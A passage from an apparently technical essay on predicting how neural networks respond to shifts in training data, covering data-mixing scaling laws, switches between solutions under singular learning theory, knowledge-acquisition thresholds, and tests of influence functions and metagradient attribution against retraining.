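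where cᵢ, kᵢ and tᵢⱼ are fitted constants. Another, from Shukor and colleagues, is

Lᵢ = Eᵢ + 1/Σⱼ Cᵢⱼπⱼ^γᵢⱼ.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derive a law from assumptions about learning. They suppose that domains share basic skills but have separate specialised ones, and that a model can learn only a limited number of skills. Raising one domain's share leaves less capacity for the others, while more examples from a domain reduce the noise in what the model learns about it. The loss becomes

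Lᵢ = cᵢxᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ(Dπᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ,

where xᵢ is the capacity that goes to domain i, which depends on all the shares, and D is the number of training tokens.

The comparison of the laws used 64 one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains from the Pile. Each law was fitted to some of the models and then used to predict the losses of the rest.

| Law | Fitted constants | Mean relative error |
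|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Ye and colleagues) | 323 | 7.0% |
| Inverse sum of powers (Shukor and colleagues) | 595 | 2.2% |
| Capacity only (Dai and Zheng) | 51 | 2.1% |
| Capacity and noise (Dai and Zheng) | 85 | 1.5% |

These percentages measure error relative to the loss itself, so they make predictions of changes in the loss look more accurate than they are. The best law's mean absolute error was 0.034, which is about a third of the change when a new mixture lowers a domain's loss by 0.1.

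Recent laws are also meant to predict the loss of larger models from smaller ones. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes laws in which the mixture changes only the lowest achievable loss from laws in which it also changes how quickly the loss falls with more parameters and data. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) likewise makes the predicted loss depend on model size and mixture together. Dai and Zheng fitted their law to models with 122 million parameters and used it to choose a good mixture for one with 1 billion.

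All of these laws can fail when the new data differs from every domain in the proxy runs, because the fit has no coefficient for such data. They can also miss an abrupt change that falls between the sampled mixtures. Training the proxies takes most of the compute these methods need. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) trained 1,024 models with 60 million parameters on 2 billion tokens each to choose among 288 domains for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the proxies took almost four times as much compute as the final model. For 24 domains, smaller proxies took about half as much as the final model.

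### Straight-line fits and the slope at h = 0

LinMix shows that even a linear function can predict the effects of very different mixtures. Baniecki and colleagues sampled extreme mixtures rather than ones near the corpus's natural proportions. In these mixtures, almost every domain was either absent or at its maximum share, about six times its natural share. A linear fit ranked held-out mixtures about as well as the best nonlinear alternative. Rankings from a fit to models with 30 million parameters also had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the results for models with 100 million.

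With 288 domains, the final model trained on the chosen mixture scored 61.5% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, compared with 55.0% for the best competing method and 54.1% for the natural proportions. Each score comes from a single training run.

A line can fit the response to data well over a wide range of shifts even when the first-order prediction fails for large ones. The slope of the fitted line is an average over the range, while the first-order response is the slope at one end. In the two-parabola example with r = 4, the least-squares line from h = 0 to h = 1 has a correlation of 0.94 with the true curve. Its slope is 0.83a, but the derivative at h = 0 is 4a, and the first-order prediction at h = 1 is four times too large.

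The extreme mixtures make curvature especially hard to detect. If a domain appears at only two levels, a straight line can join the average results at those levels regardless of the results between them. The linear fit does test whether the effects of different domains roughly add up, but it provides little information about the curve for any one domain. The method doesn't need intermediate results because the mixture it recommends is also extreme.

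Baniecki and colleagues found some evidence of curvature when they chose the final mixtures. With 24 domains, the mixture for HellaSwag worked better when they replaced each share with its logarithm, so that each addition of data from a domain counted for less than the one before.

Mixtures close to the natural proportions would be more informative about the derivative there, but they are harder to learn from. With 288 domains, the proxies' HellaSwag loss varied only a fifth as much across such mixtures as across the extreme ones. No function the researchers tried fitted the results well, and the rank correlation never exceeded 0.39, even with all 1,024 proxies. Retraining can therefore measure large effects but leave the derivative at the natural proportions very uncertain. Susceptibilities have the opposite strength, because they estimate that derivative without comparing separate training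 runs.

The choice of law matters even more when the new domain is absent from the original data, so that its share of the mixture is h. Under the exponential law, the loss along the mixture path is a constant plus an exponential in h, and its Taylor series converges at every h. If the exponent falls by 1 over a complete replacement, the first-, second- and third-order predictions miss the final loss by 58%, 21% and 5% of the total change. Under Dai and Zheng's law, the noise term is proportional to h^(−a), which becomes infinite as h approaches zero, so the loss has no Taylor series at h = 0. The real loss is finite there, even for a network that was never trained on the domain, and Dai and Zheng excluded mixtures with a share of zero when fitting such terms. Their law fits the other mixtures best, but it can't be used for a first-order prediction from h = 0 because it has no finite slope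 there.

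## When the model switches to a different solution

The series describes how the weights move within one basin, or how a cloud of weights changes shape there. But a large shift in the data can make training end in a different basin. The network then computes its answers differently, so its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can change abruptly while its training loss hardly changes.

English question formation is an example. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes a question when "does" moves to the front. A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules work here, but they differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

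In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers only on questions for which the two rules agree, and every network was perfect on new questions of the same kind. They also gave some of the networks sentences to copy unchanged, none of which were questions. None of the 50 networks learned the main-clause rule when no copied sentence had a clause embedded in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" above, but most learned it when every copied sentence had one.

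### Loss against complexity

In the Bayesian account, a solution's share of the posterior depends on how low its loss is and on how many nearby weights do almost as well. Wang and Murfet measure the number of such weights with the local learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. Then

λ = −log₂[V(ε/2)/V(ε)] in the limit as ε goes to 0.

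λ is the number of times the volume halves when we halve the allowed excess loss ε. For a parabola in one weight, the allowed range is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. With d weights and curvature in every direction, λ is d/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, the range is proportional to the fourth root of ε, so λ is only 1/4. A flat direction adds nothing to λ. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that it leaves many weights free to vary.

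Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with flat directions, combines loss and complexity in one quantity, the free energy. This is minus the logarithm of the total unnormalised probability in a solution's basin. For n examples and β = 1, it is approximately nL(w*) + λ log n. The log-odds of solution B against solution A are therefore about

n(L_A − L_B) + (λ_A − λ_B) log n.

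If the losses are equal, the posterior favours the solution with the lower λ. Otherwise the preference depends on the number of examples, n. Suppose λ is 20 for A and 30 for B. With 1,000 examples, B needs a loss 0.069 lower than A's to be equally probable. With a million examples, a difference of 0.00014 is enough.

A shift can change these odds in two ways. If one solution fits q′ better than the other, their average losses change by different amounts, and the effect on the log-odds grows in proportion to n. If both solutions fit q′ perfectly, the shift can still change the odds by changing how steeply the loss rises around each one.

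### Whether ordinary training makes the same choice

The formula describes a posterior, which an optimiser may not follow. Wang and Murfet call the link to ordinary training a hypothesis, not a theorem, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found support for a trade-off of this kind. In one experiment, each training sequence consists of balls from one of D urns, and a transformer predicts the next ball. A memorising solution predicts as if the balls come from an urn in the training data. A generalising solution allows for any urn, so it also works on new ones. When they raised D but kept the length of training fixed, the networks went from memorising to generalising. At intermediate D, longer training returned them to memorising, which has the lower training loss but is more complex.

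The free-energy formula gives the same pattern, because its loss term grows faster with n than its complexity term does. A Bayesian model with three fitted constants also predicted the networks' outputs closely, including in conditions it wasn't fitted to. But this model assumes a general preference for simplicity, so it doesn't test λ itself.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether changes in free energy predict how long a switch takes. Of 500 small networks learning addition modulo 53, 168 switched from memorising the training examples to solving unseen ones. The relationship between free energy and time was in the expected direction but weak. In a second toy model, even the direction depended on how Lakkapragada detected the switches. Both experiments tested timing, which also depends on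 the barrier between the two solutions, whereas the posterior's preference depends only on the difference between their free energies.

In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) gives reason to doubt the susceptibility calculation, which relies on the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Dong tried six ordinary training settings as stand-ins for temperature, and none of them satisfied the theorem.

*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) shows how the theorem can fail even in linear regression. Li and Goldenfeld analyse stochastic gradient descent on N examples with d weights and no penalty on large weights. When d is below N, the starting weights eventually stop mattering and the theorem holds. As d approaches N, the susceptibility of the weights and the error on new data both diverge. At d/N = 0.9, the error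 is already ten times the variance of the label noise. When d exceeds N, the theorem fails, and a fraction 1 − N/d of a disturbance to the starting weights remains however long training continues. For example, half of the disturbance remains when there are twice as many weights as examples.

This transition comes from changing the size of the model, not the data. But neural networks also often have more weights than training examples, so the solution they reach may depend on their initial weights as well as on free energy.

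### A switch that barely shows at h = 0

Suppose that A's loss is 0.005 lower than B's on q, that B's is 0.005 lower than A's on q′, and that the two solutions are equally complex. Each loss is linear in h along the mixture path, so with n = 1,000 the log-odds of B are −5 + 10h. The probability of B is

p(h) = σ(−5 + 10h),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. If φ is 0 for A and 1 for B, p(h) is also the average of φ.

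| h | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.056 | 0.085 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.122 | 0.255 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 1.46 | 0.993 |

At h = 1, the first-order expansion predicts that B remains unlikely, and the third-order expansion gives a value that is not a valid probability. The function p(h) is smooth for every real h, but it becomes infinite at the complex values 0.5 ± 0.314i. These points are about 0.59 from the origin, so the series converges only for shifts smaller than 0.59. The series converges at h = 0.5, but after three terms it has reached only half of the true value.

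With ten times as much data, the log-odds become −50 + 100h. The probability of B rises from 10% to 90% between h = 0.48 and h = 0.52, compared with between h = 0.28 and h = 0.72 for the original amount of data. At h = 0, the probability of B is about 2 × 10⁻²² and its slope is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, so no realistic measurement there could detect the coming switch, even though it is certain to happen.

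More data can also change the value of h at which the model switches. Suppose instead that A and B have the same loss on q, that B's loss on q′ is 0.01 lower, and that the −5 comes from B's greater complexity. The complexity term grows in proportion to log n and the loss term in proportion to n, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples changes the log-odds from −5 + 10h to about −6.7 + 100h. The two solutions are then equally probable at h = 0.067 instead of h = 0.5.

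### Phase transitions in physics

The simulated magnet in Elliott and Murfet's primer can switch in the same way. At low temperature nearly all of its spins align, either up or down. If N spins are fully aligned, a field of strength b makes "up" more probable than "down" by a factor of exp(2βbN), where β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0.7, a weak field of 0.01 gives odds of about 270 to 1 for a grid of 400 spins, and about 10²⁴ to 1 for 4,000 spins. As N grows, the change from down to up becomes a true jump at zero field. The number of examples n has the same effect on a switch between solutions. (Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition, a name unrelated to the first-order response.)

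A magnet can also change phase without a jump. In this model, order disappears at a critical inverse temperature of about 0.44. The susceptibility of an infinitely large magnet diverges at that point, so a linear prediction fails for even the weakest field.

When Elliott and Murfet simulated the magnet at lower temperatures, their sampler stayed in one aligned state. The covariances they measured fell sharply, although those of the full distribution, which includes both states, are large. They compare this to a local posterior confined to one basin.

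Such samples contain no information about other basins. If every sample in the logistic example is in A's basin, φ is always 0, and so are all of its covariances and higher cumulants. The series then converges immediately to the wrong answer, predicting no change at any h. Adding terms or checking for convergence wouldn't reveal the error. The prediction could still be right for a network that continues training from A, because that network might never leave A's basin.

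### Two rules for brackets

Wang and Murfet's experiment with brackets shows that first-order responses can help control such a switch. The task comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). A network classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as well formed or not. It can count, accepting any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones, or it can check the nesting, which also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. The 200,000 training strings exclude those on which the two rules give different answers, such as ))((, which has equal counts but is wrongly nested. On strings of this kind, a network scores 100% if it checks nesting and 0% if it only counts.

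Wang and Murfet selected the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring of 30 trained networks. For each of 1,024 training strings, they calculated how increasing its weight would change the estimated complexity of each solution. Since the posterior favours simpler solutions, adding strings that make one solution more complex should push training towards the other.

Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are well formed except for two extra closing brackets at the end. According to the calculation, they would make the nesting solution more complex. In "almost equal" strings, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for much of the string. These were expected to make the counting solution more complex.

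The researchers generated more strings of each kind, used them to replace other badly formed strings, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Added copies | Measured complexity | Mean accuracy where the rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 36,600 | rises for nesting, about the same for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 76,000 | falls for both, further for nesting | 0.497 |

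All 100 networks trained with the extra "almost nested" strings learned to count, as predicted. The extra "almost equal" strings also shifted the networks in the intended direction, but by making nesting simpler instead of making counting more complex. The linear approximation may have failed here, since the added copies make up more than a third of the data. Wang and Murfet attribute the larger effect of the "almost nested" strings to their rarity. About 500 in 100,000 random strings are "almost nested", compared with 3,700 that are "almost equal".

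The measured complexity is an estimate of λ, calculated as nβ times the excess loss averaged over the local posterior. If a solution fits every string perfectly, reweighting strings already in the data shouldn't change λ itself. The reweighting changes the excess loss by at most a bounded factor, and λ depends only on how fast the volume shrinks as ε falls. The estimate at a finite nβ can change, and so can a part of the free energy that doesn't grow with n but still affects the odds.

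The method also requires examples of both solutions. Wang and Murfet could compare responses in the two basins because earlier training runs had found both. If they had started with a single network that counts, they would have had no nesting solution to measure.

### Thresholds in the data mixture

Language models can also change abruptly as the share of one kind of data rises. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of invented biographies and web text, then tested whether the models could complete facts such as a person's birthplace. The share of biographies, r, is the shift size h, and r = 0 means web text alone.

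Models with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies at shares from 0.1 to 0.25, and their accuracy began to improve steadily only above 0.3. For models with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many biographies to learn, accuracy stayed near zero up to 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. Similar thresholds appeared in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and in a simple task, calculating the slope of a line.

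Longer training made little difference below the threshold. At a share of r = 0.2, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still memorized almost none. The number of training steps needed to reach 40% accuracy grew at least exponentially with 1/r.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. Suppose that a model can store a fixed amount of information, M, and that each fact has probability p among the biographies. Storing one more bit about the biographies lowers the total loss by rp. Using that bit for web text lowers it by (1 − r)g(M), where g(M) is the benefit of extra capacity for web text alone. An ideal learner stores no biographies until

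rp/(1 − r) > g(M).

Larger models have already captured the most useful patterns in web text, so both g(M) and the threshold are lower. The researchers used the fall in web-text loss with model size to predict that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact would scale as M^(−1.283), falling by a factor of 2.4 each time model size doubles. The measured exponent was −1.152. A data source can therefore be useful to a larger model even if a small proxy model learns nothing from it.

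One remedy that follows from this account is to discard some of the biographies so that the remaining ones appear more often. The threshold can be sharp. When Gu and colleagues kept 56.25% of the biographies, a 410-million-parameter model reached 39.8% accuracy, but when they kept 62.5%, accuracy fell back to nearly zero.

In this theory, the loss on the biographies is constant below the threshold, so all of its derivatives at r = 0 are zero. A Taylor series of any length then predicts that the model never learns the biographies. Real data may behave more smoothly because it mixes facts that differ in frequency and difficulty. If the thresholds for many facts are spread evenly between r = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the total number of facts learned rises linearly over that range, even though the model learns each fact abruptly. Gu and colleagues also expect the transitions to be less apparent in such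 data.

Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into plain text, which can teach a model to continue a repeated sequence. The skill appeared in all 10 runs above a certain concentration of these passages and in none of the 12 below it. Models also took longer to learn the skill the longer they had trained on plain text beforehand, and after enough plain text they never learned it. Many of the comparisons rest on two to five runs each, but if the result holds more widely, the final mixture alone doesn't determine which solution a network reaches.

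### Jumps that are smooth in another measure

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model must get ten tokens in a row right and gets each one right independently with probability a, its score is a¹⁰. As a rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.001 to 0.03 to 0.35. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden gains in language models arise this way. Scoring doesn't explain the biographies result, where the threshold also appeared in the loss.

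Other jumps appear because researchers train only one network at each setting. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. Networks of the same size fell into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. As the networks got larger, the most common score jumped, but the share of successful networks mostly rose gradually. With only one network per size, the score could jump from one size to the next because the random seeds put the two networks in different groups.

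Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups when they varied the data. They took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last layers with random weights, and retrained it on news mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds per mixture. When 5% of the data was questions, most of the models failed to answer in the right format. At 10%, some still failed and others scored at least as well as guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored about as well as guessing or better. The two groups at 10% also appeared in the loss, so they weren't an artefact of scoring.

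The series can still be partly useful because it predicts an average over retrained networks, which can be smooth even when each network either succeeds or fails. But smoothness doesn't guarantee a good prediction, since the logistic example is also smooth and its first three terms are useless at h = 1. The average may also not describe any individual network well. For example, a mean accuracy of 50% might come from networks that each score either 0% or 100%.

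We can do better by expanding the log-odds instead of the probability. In the logistic example they are −5 + 10h, so a first-order expansion is exact at every h. More generally, the slope of the log-odds at h = 0 is

nβ(⟨ΔL⟩_A − ⟨ΔL⟩_B),

where each average is over samples from that solution's own basin. Neither sampler needs to cross from one basin to the other. The starting odds could come from the share of training runs that reach B on the original data, provided that some do. The log-odds will usually curve as the solutions themselves change, but they may curve much less than the probability. As with the brackets, however, someone has to find solution B first.

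### Warning signs

Several measurements can suggest that a switch is near:

- **The variance of ΔL grows along the path.** In the logistic example, the part of the variance that comes from the difference between the solutions is 38 times larger at h = 0.5 than at h = 0. A negative third cumulant of ΔL at h = 0 means that the variance will at first increase with h. A flattening loss within one basin can also raise the variance, so this sign isn't specific to a switch.
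- **Networks with different seeds disagree on new inputs while agreeing on familiar ones.** A handful of seeds may not reveal this. If 10% of runs reach the other solution, five runs will miss it 59% of the time.
- **Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs oscillates during training.** Qin and colleagues varied the number of distinct sentence structures in the copied sentences. With fewer than five, networks memorised the structures, and with at least 50 they settled on a general rule. Between about five and 20, their accuracy on unfamiliar questions kept rising and falling.
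- **Samplers that start from different solutions give different averages at the same h.** At least one of them is then probably stuck in its basin, and neither average describes the full posterior.
- **A component that the new solution needs starts to form.** Dong used the strength of attention to the previous token to predict when the repetition skill would appear. On six models not used to fit the prediction, the median error was 5%, even though the skill itself was still at its baseline.

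The overall loss is a poor indicator of a switch to a different solution. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss falls steadily whether the training data contains 10 tasks or 100, but the test loss rises with 10 tasks and falls with 100. Dong's models lost the ability to learn the repetition skill while their validation loss kept falling smoothly. The loss on the relevant data can be more informative, as it was for the biographies, but only if the developer already knows which data to check.

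## Testing predictions by retraining neural networks

The only direct way to check a predicted response is to train new networks on the shifted data and measure their behaviour. Retrained networks also differ for reasons unrelated to the shift, such as their random starting weights, so a careless test can make a good prediction look wrong or a bad one look right.

### Designing the test

A sound test covers several shift sizes, for example h = 0.02, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At each size, we train networks from several random seeds on q_h. We also train networks from the same seeds on the original data, for the same number of steps. The measured change is the average difference between the two networks with the same seed. Comparing the new networks with the existing one instead would mix the effect of the data with the random variation of a single run.

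The number of seeds depends on how small a change we want to detect. Suppose the difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.02. Five pairs then give a standard error of about 0.009, so a true change of 0.05 is clear, but a change of 0.005 can't be distinguished from noise. Measuring the smaller change with the same relative precision takes 100 times as many pairs. The first-order prediction is most reliable for small shifts, but these are also the hardest to check by retraining.

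Ranking, direction and size each need their own score. For ranking, we can use the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes over many different shifts. For direction, we count how often the signs agree, leaving out changes that are too small to tell from noise. For size, we divide the error by the measured change:

|T_k(h) − f(h)| / |f(h) − f(0)|.

A ratio of 0 means the prediction is perfect, and a ratio of 1 means it is no better than predicting no change. Noise also limits the correlation that a perfect prediction can reach. If half of the variance in the measured changes comes from the random seeds, the limit is about 0.71.

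Testing a prediction requires some evaluation data that was not used to choose the shift. A developer who tries 20 reweightings and keeps the one with the best benchmark score has used that benchmark for tuning, so its score no longer tests the prediction. The same problem arises if the developer uses the benchmark to choose settings such as nβ, the anchor strength γ and the strength of the shift. The safest procedure is to write down the predictions before retraining and to include observables that nobody looked at while tuning.

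It also helps to sample the local posterior at h itself, if there is enough compute. If T_k(h) differs from the posterior average at h, the series has failed and more terms might help. If T_k(h) matches that average but not the behaviour of the retrained networks, the posterior doesn't describe what training does, so more terms won't help.

### Early doubts about deep networks

Researchers first tested influence functions on neural networks by deleting one training example at a time, which is a tiny shift. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with a network that classified iris flowers using five hidden neurons, small enough to compute the exact Hessian. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.97. Without the penalty, the Hessian had no inverse until they added damping,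 and the correlation was 0.51. Widening a network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

On images of handwritten digits, the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a small convolutional network with only 2,600 weights and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. In the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. However, most of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had linear correlations above 0.6 for the highest-loss image.

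For ImageNet, even the measured effects were unreliable. The dataset has 1.2 million photographs, so deleting one changes less than a millionth of the data. For each of 50 photographs, Basu, Pope and Feizi took a trained ResNet-50 and continued its training for two epochs (passes through the data) without that photograph. The measured effects had almost no correlation with the predictions. But two more epochs on all of the data changed the loss on one of the two test photographs by 0.68, so the effect of further training could easily be much larger than the effect of the deletion. They suggested deleting groups of examples instead.

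### Five sources of disagreement

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the difference between influence function estimates and retraining results into five parts. They started from full retraining and changed the training problem step by step until its solution was the influence function estimate. At each step they measured how much the network's outputs on the training data changed.

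The first part is the warm-start gap. Retraining usually begins from untrained weights (a cold start), but an influence function describes what happens near the trained weights, which is closer to continuing training from them (a warm start). When many solutions fit the data equally well, cold and warm starts can end at different ones.

The proximity gap arises because damping, like the anchor, penalises movement away from the trained weights, while a retrained network has no such penalty.

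The non-convergence gap arises because developers normally stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. If training continues without one example, the weights move mostly because of the extra training. Bae and colleagues replace the loss on the original data with a term that penalises changes in the network's predictions, so the current weights are already optimal and only removing the example can move them.

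The linearization error comes from keeping only the first-order term, and the solver error comes from computing H⁻¹∇φ approximately.

| Part | Can terms in h², h³ and so on remove it? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | No | Follow training from its original start |
| Proximity gap | No | Use less damping or a weaker anchor |
| Non-convergence gap | No | Train for longer, or compare runs of equal length |
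| Linearization error | Yes, inside the radius of convergence | Take several smaller steps |
| Solver error | No | Use a more accurate solver |

The series can converge only to the solution of the problem it expands. Suppose that deleting a group of examples raises a test loss by 0.50 after full retraining, by 0.40 after a warm start, and by 0.25 when damping restrains the weights. If the first-order estimate for the damped problem is 0.22, adding all the higher-order terms can only bring it to 0.25, half the change under full retraining.

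When a single example was deleted, the first three parts were the largest in every neural network that Bae and colleagues tried. The linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks. In a network with two hidden layers, the predicted changes in test loss had a correlation of only 0.03 with retraining, but 0.97 with the solution of the modified problem, which includes damping and the penalty on changed predictions. In logistic regression, the correlation with retraining was 0.999.

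Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate how a network would change if it had to do worse on one example while its other predictions and its weights stayed nearly the same, which is different from retraining it. These estimates are useful for finding mislabelled examples but less useful for forecasting the behaviour of a network trained from scratch on other data.

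As Bae and colleagues removed more examples, making the shift larger, the linearization error rose sharply, so higher-order terms have more error to correct. The warm-start gap also rose, and adding terms does not close it. Stronger damping reduced the linearization error but widened the proximity gap, so a series that behaves well under heavy damping could still be far from the retrained network. This may partly explain why the second-order term hardly helped in the small MNIST network described earlier.

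Both groups also varied the width of their networks, and their results seem to conflict. Basu, Pope and Feizi found that predictions were less accurate in wider networks, while Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error was smaller. Both results can hold if wider networks respond more linearly but have more solutions that retraining could reach.

### Differentiating through the training run

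Instead of assuming that training ends at a minimum, we can differentiate the training procedure itself. Let ρ be the weight on one training example, and let η be the learning rate. A step of gradient descent changes the network's weights from w_t to

w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇L(w_t),

where L now includes the example with weight ρ. If d_t is the derivative of w_t with respect to ρ, and H_t is the Hessian at that step, then

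d_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t)d_t − η∇ℓ(w_t),

where ℓ is the loss on the example. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the second adds the example's push at the present step. Since ρ does not affect the starting weights, d_0 = 0. At the end of training, multiplying d_T by the gradient of φ gives the response of φ.

This calculation needs no inverse Hessian. Suppose that the push is constant and that the curvature in its direction is k. After T steps, the weights have moved by the push times

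[1 − (1 − ηk)ᵀ]/k,

where the T in the exponent is the number of steps. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, this factor is 1 for k = 1, the same as in the influence function. For k = 0.0001 it is about 99.5, while the inverse Hessian gives 10,000. The limited length of training keeps the movement in flat directions finite, so there is no need for damping or an anchor.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses this derivative to predict the effect of removing data. The method, also called MAGIC, works backwards from the last training step and computes the effect of every training example on one observable in a single pass. It keeps the starting weights and data order fixed, so the prediction is for one particular training run. In Bae and colleagues' terms, this removes the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps and most of the solver error, so almost all the remaining error is linearization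 error.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same seed. For each test example, they computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Chen, Golubovic and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 300 retrained networks at each removal size. Removing a fraction p of the data corresponds to h = −p/(1 − p).

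| Study | Network | Share removed | h | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, photographs | 1% | −0.010 | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | 1% | −0.010 | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, photographs | 1% | −0.010 | 0.909 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, photographs | 5% | −0.053 | 0.778 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-2-style model, fine-tuning | 1% | −0.010 | 0.995 |
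| Chen and colleagues | GPT-2-style model, fine-tuning | 5% | −0.053 | 0.996 |

With 1% of the training data removed, the best earlier methods reached a correlation of about 0.25 for ResNet-9. Their predictions were also the wrong size, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them before plotting. MAGIC's predictions were nearly exact without rescaling. The correlations fell as the share removed rose towards 20%, which Ilyas and Engstrom attribute to curvature. The GPT-2-style model showed no such decline at 5%. Its fine-tuning started from a trained model and used only 2,048 passages, so its weights probably moved less than the image classifier's.

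These results are the best evidence that a first-order prediction can get the size of a change in a neural network's behaviour right. But a random subset is a poor model of a distribution shift, because its distribution is almost the same as q and ΔL is mostly sampling noise. For 10,000 images drawn at random, the typical spread of ΔL across the posterior is about a hundredth of the spread for a single image. The decline from 0.909 to 0.778 therefore occurred while the data distribution hardly changed. Removing 10,000 images of one kind would be a much larger shift at the same h.

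The derivative must also predict the effect of finite changes in the data's weights, and in many standard training procedures it doesn't. The outcome can swing back and forth with tiny changes in these weights, so even the exact derivative poorly predicts the effect of a slightly larger change. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) shows how to modify training to make the response smoother, and applies such derivatives to models with up to 2 billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest a simpler remedy, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The prediction then ignores the data's effect during those steps, which may matter if they determine which solution the network reaches.

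Each backward pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, and each observable needs its own pass. Chen and colleagues tried to cover 500 test images with only 100 passes. One of their methods recovered the whole table of effects with an overall error of 16%, but its predictions had a mean rank correlation of only 0.34 with the results of retraining. The overall error gives most weight to test images with large effects, so it can be small even when the predictions for most images are poor. A second method, which gives every image equal weight, reached a mean correlation of 0.45.

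For a single proposed shift, running the recursion forwards takes less computation. One forward pass gives the change in the final weights, and from that the first-order change in every observable. Chen and colleagues use such forward passes in their methods. Differentiating a second time along the same shift would in principle give the h² term, and few other errors would obscure whether that term improves the prediction.

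### Predicting one run or many

Fixing the seed makes a near-perfect correlation possible. For a network with a new seed, Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

(prediction − average outcome)² + variance between seeds.

A better prediction reduces only the first part. Distributional data attribution therefore tries to predict how the data changes the whole distribution of retrained networks, including its average, its spread and the share of networks that learn a particular rule. Testing such a prediction requires many seeds at each h, because a single run gives little information about a distribution.

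Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate single-run predictions over many seeds gives an accurate prediction of the average. But averaging first-order predictions works only while each run responds smoothly. Suppose each network switches from one solution to another at its own value of h, with these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of networks that have switched is then h, which has a slope of 1. Each run, however, has a slope of 0 at h = 0, so the average of the single-run slopes is also 0.

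The Bayesian influence functions of Kreer and colleagues average over nearby weights instead of training runs. This avoids one source of solver error and reduces the non-convergence gap, but the anchor still causes a proximity gap, and sampling near one solution leaves the warm-start gap. The method lost to a Hessian-based one in the retraining test mentioned earlier, probably because sampling adds its own errors, so avoiding an approximation in the formula doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

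### Speeding up and delaying the induction circuit

Other experiments use first-order responses to choose a change in the data, apply it at a strength far outside the small-shift range, and retrain. Wang and Murfet did this with a language model of 3 million parameters. Their target was the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that lets a transformer continue a repeated sequence. After "the cat … the", for example, the circuit makes "cat" more likely. Heads in the first layer record which token came before each one, and heads in the second layer use this to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared.

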